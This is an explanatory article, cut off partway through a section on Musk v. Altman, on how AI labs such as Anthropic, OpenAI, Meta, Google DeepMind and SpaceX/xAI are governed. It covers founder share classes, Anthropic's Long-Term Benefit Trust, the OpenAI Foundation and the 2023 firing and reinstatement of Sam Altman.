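# Corporate governance of AI labs: chief executive power, non-disclosure agreements and the limits of self-governance

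## What self-governance at an AI lab means

Corporate governance is the system of offices, rules and contracts through which people direct a company and hold its managers to account. Most of the subject concerns whether managers waste money and whether owners get their share. At an AI lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, the same system also determines whether a new model is safe enough to release, a decision over which the law gives the company considerable discretion. Self-governance means that a lab's own board, staff, policies and promises control its conduct without legal compulsion.

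Much of the argument about self-governance concerns five labs. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT (Moore, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, 2026). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) traces Meta Superintelligence Labs to a phone call between Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer. Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Under changes announced in August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu leads it as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, while Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run the unit, became its chair (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI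 momentum*, 2026). Elon Musk is founder, chief executive and chairman of SpaceX, which acquired the AI company xAI in February 2026 (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

Shareholders own a company, elect its board of directors and can vote the directors out. The board appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post explaining the company's own unusual structure, describes this default arrangement. It adds that directors are also tied to shareholders because only shareholders can sue them for failing in their duties and because companies often pay them in stock.

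Some founders have authority over the people who are supposed to oversee them. This is called founder control, and it comes from share or board rights that let founders decide company matters whatever other owners want. SpaceX's filing, for example, describes one class of share with ten votes and another with one, and warns buyers that Musk will control the outcome of shareholder votes. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive can still advise him, but they are unlikely to dismiss him.

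A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for somebody else's benefit. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders two main duties, care and loyalty. Care means reading the papers and asking questions before voting, while loyalty rules out, for example, steering a contract to a relative's firm. American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a personal stake. The board of an ordinary company can therefore postpone a risky model on the grounds that a disaster would hurt the company too.

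That freedom shrinks when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example when he spoke to Ortutay for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers, Gadinis said, that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

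### Nonprofits, ordinary companies and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It must spend any money it earns on its stated purpose, and its directors owe their duty to that purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 its leaders needed large sums for research, so they added a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on what investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained that the directors could fire Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft because Microsoft, despite having invested $13 billion, had neither a board seat nor a vote to remove a director. Such investors still have informal leverage. Microsoft, for example, supplied the computing power OpenAI depended on and could have threatened to withhold it.

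Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary for-profit companies. Their directors may spend money on safety research or turn down a profitable product if they can connect the choice to the company's long-run interest. Some people who have worked inside such a company find this requirement confining. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found a public benefit corporation. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that do not serve the company's purest financial interests.

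A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic both now have this form. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the chapter of state law that governs Anthropic, requires a board to balance the shareholders' money, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

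The duty is looser than it sounds. Directors satisfy it with any decision that is informed, free of personal interest, and not so poor "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years, but the board picks the objectives and the measures, and the company need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Ortutay cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

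Delaware's Court of Chancery, the main American court for company disputes, issued its first decision on public benefit corporations in July 2026. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), shareholders of a public benefit corporation sued after a sale of control. In an ordinary company, the *Revlon* doctrine requires directors to seek the best price reasonably available in such a sale. The judge concluded that *Revlon* does not impose that standard of conduct on directors of a public benefit corporation, but left open whether courts should examine such sales more closely than other decisions. The directors won because the shareholders had not overcome the statute's protection for informed and disinterested decisions. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*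 (2026) describes the directors' task as balancing several interests, including shareholder value. On that reading, the directors in Gadinis's Twitter example could have turned Musk down.

The public benefit corporation form allows directors to put the public first but does little to make them do so. Anthropic concedes in its own post that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders. To address this, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors and have no financial stake.

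### The agency problem

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the legal relationship underlying the first difficulty. A principal instructs an agent to act on its behalf and under its control, as a client instructs a lawyer or a corporation instructs its director. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and may have different goals. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs.

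The most important information gap at a lab is between the chief executive and the board. The chief executive can find out which safety tests a model failed, which researchers objected and how much time the testers had. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and rely on information from management, whom they are supposed to supervise. Suppose a safety team finds a serious flaw on Monday, but executives who want to launch on Friday leave it out of their slides for Thursday's board meeting. The directors have all the legal power they need to intervene, including the power to replace the chief executive, but they have no reason to use it because they don't know about the flaw.

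A company has a full-time chief executive because that person knows more about it than part-time directors do. Directors who overruled technical judgments after a briefing they only half understood could easily make worse decisions. Schuett and colleagues instead propose an ally inside the company who is independent of management and reports to the board. An internal audit team or an ethics board could fill this role. Employees who can take a concern straight to a director serve the same purpose.

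### The externality problem

The second difficulty, externalities, would remain even if the chief executive told the board everything. An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on a third party who never agreed to it. In its post, Anthropic cites factory pollution and the financial risk that banks create as familiar examples, and argues that AI may produce larger externalities than any before. Customers and workers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with.

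An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A lab can release a model that will earn its owners 10 units of money, but there is a 1% chance that somebody will use it to do damage of 1,500. The expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by its probability, is 15. A catastrophe on that scale would bankrupt the lab, but shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what their shares are worth. If the shares are worth 300, the owners' part of the expected harm is 1% of 300, or 3.

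| | Gain from the release | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10 | 3 | +7 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | −5 |

A board that serves its owners perfectly will approve this release, although the release leaves the world worse off by 5. If owners always bear a fifth of the harm, they lose by going ahead only if the expected harm exceeds 50, while everyone taken together loses once it exceeds 10. Lawsuits would not make the owners bear more of the harm in this example, because a court cannot collect more than the lab has, and the calculation already assumes that the owners lose all of it.

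The table's zero for outside gains is open to dispute, because new models may speed up medical research or teach people things, and the lab's prices will not capture all of that value. If the outside gain is 8, the total becomes +3 and the release is worth making. When outside gains are larger and profits are small, a board that considered only its owners would be too cautious. Anthropic adds that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, since revenue pays for the models its safety researchers work on. That is plausible for ordinary product decisions. The conflict arises over rare and very large harms, which is also where Anthropic expects its trust to matter.

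Paying directors and executives in stock, the usual remedy for the agency problem, does not help with this one and may make it worse. It encourages them to judge decisions as the owners would, and this release is worth +7 to the owners. Directors of a public benefit corporation may lawfully count the other 12 and refuse, but they may also lawfully approve if they are informed and disinterested. Under the Delaware statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly.

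### Contracts, promises and outside checks

The contracts that labs sign with their staff matter to self-governance because directors depend on what other people tell them. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal specified information. Nearly every technology company uses them, and a lab has good reason to keep its trade secrets, or a method for making a weapon, confidential. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism reveals no secret. If a former employee thinks that a lab rushed its testing, for example, a non-disclosure agreement may stop her from publishing the test results, while a non-disparagement clause may stop her from telling a journalist that she has lost confidence in the management.

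A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. A typical one might commit the lab to test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and to tighten security if it can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these policies item by item. One developer's framework acknowledges that AI may impose "serious negative externalities on society", but it scored zero for oversight of decisions by a governing body other than the board of directors because it mentions no such body.

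Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law compels a company to make or keep. Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", was also a voluntary commitment. It featured prominently in the prospectus for the company's 2004 share sale but, as Ortutay notes, had no legal force. Leaders of AI companies signed another voluntary commitment at the White House in September 2026, an accord that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Rugaber and colleagues. A company may keep such a promise for years, out of conviction or to protect its reputation, but it remains free to change it.

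External oversight means checks by a body that the lab does not control, such as a regulator, a court or a state attorney general. An auditor hired by the lab is harder to classify. The auditor may be honest and expert, but the lab usually writes the contract, which sets what the auditor may see and publish.

### Four questions to ask of any lab

Assessing self-governance at an AI lab starts with identifying who makes the decisions. If the organisation chart names a committee or a board, it also matters who appoints its members and who can remove them. The next question is whether directors receive test results and dissenting opinions from the people who produced them, or only a summary from the executives who want to launch.

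Self-governance also covers who may speak about safety problems. Schuett and colleagues describe an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model. A research lead who wants to release the model threatens to fire anyone who talks. Whether the board learns of the flaw depends on the engineer's contract, the law, and whether the engineer has someone safe to tell.

The last question is who can stop a release. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which governance can reduce risk, and they distinguish bodies whose decisions bind the company from bodies that advise it. In 2022 Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. A useful test of any person or committee that a lab presents as a safeguard is whether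 the chief executive can go ahead over their objection.

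## Finding out who can overrule the chief executive

The head of a lab can disregard advice, so overruling one depends on the power of dismissal. The first question is therefore who elects the directors and who can remove them. The second is how the votes are divided, because the right to vote gives little power to shareholders who are always outvoted. The third is who can change the rules, since a founder who would lose under the present rules may be able to rewrite them. The last is what information the overseers receive and who prepares it. This comes last because good briefings cannot make up for directors who owe their seats to the person they supervise.

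Companies give most of the answers in documents they must file before selling shares to the public. In the United States, the main one is the registration statement, or Form S-1, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and, as Anthropic (2026) announced, closed the sale on 20 November at $83 a share.

Until that autumn, outsiders had to guess at important parts of the company's structure. In a LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out by elimination who had elected one director, and complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, made the same complaint about the trust's rules. Four days later, the company filed its trust and founder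 agreements with the S-1, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share. Two of them consist of a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
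| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers whatever the company puts to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. If the Class A holders have 499 million votes between them, the founders' single share counts for 501 million, so the founders win even if every Class A holder votes against them. Issuing more stock makes no difference, because the founders' share always carries 50.1% of the vote. If the Class A votes double to 998 million, the founders' share counts for 1,002 million.

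Outsiders have less than 49.9% because the co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that both hold Class N shares, and that Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock after the sale and Google 13.4%.

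The founders hold this control as a group. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are two of the seven. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of the other five could outvote both Amodeis. If no majority forms, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a proposal that Class A holders favour by 60 to 40 gets the same split from the founders' share and passes. Public shareholders therefore have real influence over general votes only when the founders deadlock. Even then Dario Amodei has some extra weight, because he votes the shares of two charities under proxies that, as Rijo found, the charities cannot revoke.

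The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves the same power with fewer people. With three founders left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

### The trust and its directors

The general vote fills only three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, although Zinner notes that one of those seats requires additional approval. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust's power and the founders' 50.1% apply to different votes, so they should not be added together or subtracted from each other. Four of the seven directors are enough to dismiss a chief executive, and the founders cannot vote out the trust's four in a general election.

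In early October 2026, however, loops counted only three of the trust's directors on the board: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat, which would have given the trust a majority, had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on Amodei's own dismissal would presumably have counted as a conflict, but a vote on whether to postpone a model would not, so the trust's three directors could not have forced a delay that the other three opposed.

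According to Popular AI, the S-1 denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model release reckless, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to overrule Amodei or dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who would. That process could work against a chief executive who had been careless for a year, but it may be too slow to stop a launch planned within days.

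Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. Four of the five seats were filled when the company went public. Lichtenberg describes them as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

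In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) says it wants trustees with expertise in many areas, and stresses that they are independent of managers and investors and own no equity. These are reasonable qualifications for people who choose directors, because judging whether someone will stand up to a chief executive takes experience of people and institutions more than knowledge of neural networks. They are less convincing if the trustees also have to recognise for themselves that a safety test was inadequate, since they would then need advice from someone who does not report to Amodei.

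Some of the board's arrangements also bring management closer to its overseers. Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, which treats it as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most of the board seats, and excuses it from some of the usual independence rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president, on the nominations committee. The committee does not choose new trustees, but it receives advance notice of appointments, so she learns who the trustees plan to appoint before they do it.

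When Anthropic filed its S-1, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, who both came to the board through the trust. According to loops, Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. On loops's reading, the notice gives trustees time to act through their directors, but they have no separate veto. The trustees can also object publicly, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust.

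### Who can change Anthropic's rules

When a Delaware company amends its certificate of incorporation, the board usually proposes the change and the shareholders vote on it, with a separate vote for any class of share whose rights the change would damage. Anthropic's founders can defeat any amendment in the general vote. But they cannot pass one that the board refuses to propose, and the trust's directors are the majority of the board when all four seats are filled. Under the September 2026 certificate, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock also required the trust's consent.

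When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The company called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. Employees seem to have gained a role in it since then. Mowshowitz, after reading the S-1, reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares exist for a short list of such special votes.

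The failsafe has a sensible purpose, because trustees who pick their own successors answer to nobody, and a trust that came under a foreign government's influence or lost its judgment could do a lot of damage with four board seats. The failsafe also requires the employees' agreement, so the founders cannot abolish their overseers by themselves.

The strength of this protection depends on the employees. They know more about the models than any outside shareholder, and some of them joined because of the company's stated mission. But they also work for the chief executive the trust is supposed to check, and Rijo found that they forfeit their voting stock if they go to a competitor. A researcher who resigns in protest and joins another lab therefore loses her vote when she has most reason to use it. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly sided with Sam Altman when his board dismissed him in 2023. If Anthropic's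 trustees ever forced out Amodei, similar loyalty from employees might be enough for him and the other founders to take away the trust's power.

At Anthropic, four directors elected by the trust can dismiss the chief executive, and neither he nor the investors can stop them in an ordinary vote. Whether the dismissal would last could depend on the company's staff.

### OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring

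OpenAI has no equivalent of the founders' share. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit above it the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation then held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that would give it the right to additional shares if the company's share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

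The Foundation has a special right to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time, even though it holds only 26% of the shares. Later sales of stock can reduce that stake without affecting the right. In this respect the Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which elects four of seven directors.

The Foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors, so the board fills its own vacancies. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Altman was on both boards.

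This overlap weakens the check considerably. Suppose OpenAI Group's directors approve a launch because a competitor is about to release something similar. The Foundation can replace them, but its board has nearly the same members, who would have to conclude that they had just made a serious mistake. They would also have heard the same presentations from the same executives. If the boards were separate, the Foundation's directors would review the decision without having made it.

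The overlap between the boards does have advantages. Directors who attend the company's own meetings can ask questions before a decision is made. A wholly separate Foundation board would depend even more on what managers chose to tell it. It is probably best to have some directors on both boards and enough on the Foundation's alone to form an independent view.

The two attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring pushed OpenAI slightly in that direction. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Both attached conditions. One condition gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not also serve on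 the company's board. Another required the company to give notice of significant changes to its governance, which makes it harder to change the rules without anyone noticing.

The most unusual condition requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the company's mission on matters of safety and security, and not the financial interests of shareholders. In the earlier example of a release worth 7 units to the owners and minus 12 to everyone else, Anthropic's directors could weigh the owners' gain against the loss to others, while OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the owners' gain. They could not use revenue to justify the release, but they could still approve it if they honestly believed it served humanity, and OpenAI's mission is broad enough to leave plenty of room for that belief.

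The conditions also strengthened the legal basis of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation, chaired by Kolter, that oversees how the company handles safety. It can require precautions before a release, or halt the release, even when a model falls within the company's own risk limits. Under the test at the end of the previous section, the committee is formally a real safeguard, because Altman, who left it in 2024, has no right to go ahead over its objection.

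Kolter cannot sit on the company's board while he chairs the committee, but he can observe its meetings and receives the safety information that its directors get. This deals with part of the fourth step, because he does not have to rely on a summary of what the directors heard. He still depends on company staff to include awkward test results in the directors' papers.

There are two reasons for caution. Three of the committee's four members at the time of the restructuring also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so they had duties at the company whose releases they could halt. And when the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality. The public therefore cannot tell how often the committee uses its power or, if it never has, whether it saw no need to or did not dare.

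### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The founders of the other three labs' parent companies rely on a simpler device, a class of share that carries ten votes. In a company with 100 shares, a founder who owns ten of these has 100 votes. The public owns the other 90 shares, with one vote each, and has 90 votes. The founder therefore wins every election while owning a tenth of the company.

Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025 while owning roughly 13% of its shares. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect different directors. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every Meta share one vote, but Zuckerberg's own votes have been enough to defeat these proposals.

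Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together had slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet at the end of 2024. Neither has a majority alone, and neither is chief executive. Unlike Meta, Alphabet therefore has two people outside the chief executive's office who can together replace the board and, through it, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The head of Google DeepMind reports to Pichai, so there are at least two levels of authority above the person who runs the lab. However, Page and Brin may not follow the lab's safety work closely, and their votes do not oblige them to.

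At SpaceX, Elon Musk holds both top offices and controls the shareholder vote. If he decides to release a model over the objections of his safety staff, they have no one above him in the company to appeal to. None of these three companies has a counterpart to Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation, so only courts and regulators outside the company can overrule Zuckerberg or Musk.

### The case for founder control and the case against it

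Supporters of founder control argue that safety costs money now, while its benefit, if any, is disasters that never happen. Shareholders may not have the patience for this. If an ordinary company delayed its best model by three months for further testing and its share price fell by a fifth, an impatient fund could buy a stake and campaign to replace the directors with people who would release models faster. At Anthropic, the fund could buy every Class A share that the founders don't own and still lose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from this kind of pressure. Anthropic's leaders had not had such votes before.

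Founder control has become common, and investors have not obviously suffered from it. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because founders with the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it. The figures also measure only what shareholders earned, and a lab could earn high returns for its shareholders while putting everyone else at risk.

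The objection to founder control is that nobody can correct a founder who is wrong. A founder may start out cautious and become reckless after a few years of success, or may be so sure of his good intentions that he stops listening to people who doubt them. The votes that let him stay cautious when investors objected will also let him be reckless. At Meta and SpaceX, this objection seems to me close to unanswerable as far as the company's internal checks go. It is weaker at Anthropic while the trust has its four directors, and Amodei's co-founders also have some power to restrain him.

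Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share would keep its votes even if they gave away 98%. Scholars of corporate governance usually worry about people who have a great deal of control and little money at stake, because they can make expensive mistakes with other people's savings. For the externality problem, however, a smaller stake could be an advantage. A founder who stands to gain little from a risky release has less reason to approve it, though he may still want to win the race out of pride.

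Voting control also protects founders from shareholder pressure but not from other commercial pressure. Anthropic had about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to Zinner. Several suppliers are also shareholders without votes, and their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo reports. Zinner rightly adds that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. But a lab that needs to hit a revenue target has a reason to release its next model on time, whoever controls the shareholder vote. Competition creates similar pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, without a shareholder revolt forcing the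 change.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, has studied unequal voting rights and the promises companies make to people other than their shareholders. In the podcast interview *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) asked him what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. His earlier work gives reason to doubt that good intentions are enough. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that directors have strong incentives to favour shareholders, because shareholders elect them and much of their pay is in company stock, and few incentives to sacrifice profit for anyone else. On their account, freeing directors from shareholders does not solve the problem, because it makes directors less accountable to shareholders without making them accountable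 to workers or the public.

In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in American states whose laws allowed directors to consider employees, suppliers and local communities. The directors negotiated higher prices for shareholders and often secured benefits for executives and for themselves, but they obtained very little for anyone else.

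Those were ordinary companies whose shareholders elected the whole board, so the result applies most directly to a lab that relies on the public benefit corporation form and its directors' consciences. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both try to change the incentive by letting people with no shares of their own to protect appoint directors. The founders' share at Anthropic instead removes pressure from investors without replacing it, so safety depends on the founders' own judgment in any vote they control.

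When the Class F share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly moved away from this structure, towards electing every director each year. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The trustees would then have to choose directors for a lab that the trust's designers had left, with far less risk that a popular founder would rally the staff against them.

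## What happened when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. This episode offers more evidence than any other on whether a legal right to remove the head of a lab works in practice.

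OpenAI's directors had the formal power, or legal right, to dismiss Altman, and even the later review that criticised them accepted this. Over a weekend, they lost effective power, the ability to make the decision last when other people resisted it. The reasons matter to any lab whose safeguards depend on a right of dismissal, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do today.

### From the vote to the return

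Six people sat on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which governed the whole company. Three of them worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a research centre at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

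On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman at a virtual meeting. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he had not known what his colleagues were planning, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024). In that day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said that Brockman would keep his job, but he resigned the same day.

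The directors then lost the support of the other executives. Two years later, in sworn testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever described a meeting where the executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned. As he remembered it, Toner answered that a collapse would be consistent with the mission. Her answer made some legal sense, since a nonprofit's directors serve its purpose, but it was a poor way to win over people who worked there.

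Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, while the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had appointed on Friday, moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes texts she sent Altman during the crisis, in which she told him that his prospects were "directionally very bad" and that a "rando Twitch guy" would replace him.

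On Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Altman later thanked Microsoft's leaders for having been "ready to welcome all of us" in a message OpenAI published.

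On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo was the only member of the previous board to stay. Microsoft received a seat for an observer, who could attend meetings but not vote.

Altman testified in 2026 that he had been willing to return only if a stable board that "would work with me" replaced the old one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A lawyer for Elon Musk also pressed him about vetting the new directors with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

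The old directors did win some concessions. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, Brockman did not regain his seat when Altman did, and the new directors ordered an outside review of the firing. But Altman was able to set conditions for the choice of his own supervisors, so he was probably in a stronger position after his dismissal than before it.

### Sutskever's memo

The most important document from the time is a memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year but didn't consider it feasible until several departures from the board left Altman's friends without an obvious majority. After he talked with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever replied with the memo. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives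 and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

Accounts of the memo's length differ because some include a second memo. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives 52 pages, the figure from Sutskever's deposition. That figure covers only the memo about Altman, and Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman. The New Yorker counted about 70 pages covering both men, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. If both counts are right, the Brockman memo is a little under 20 pages long.

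Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wrote, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, and she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him. The memo also listed people the directors might want to question, but Sutskever did not know whether anybody had spoken to them. Asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it had not occurred to him.

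OpenAI's lawyer drew out most of these admissions, and she had an obvious interest in making the memo look weak. The admissions still limit how the memo can be used. It is good evidence of what information the directors had when they voted, but much poorer evidence that any particular incident happened as he described it.

### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

The directors' reasons became public mainly through a lawsuit that Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, filed in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business that enriched them. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty.

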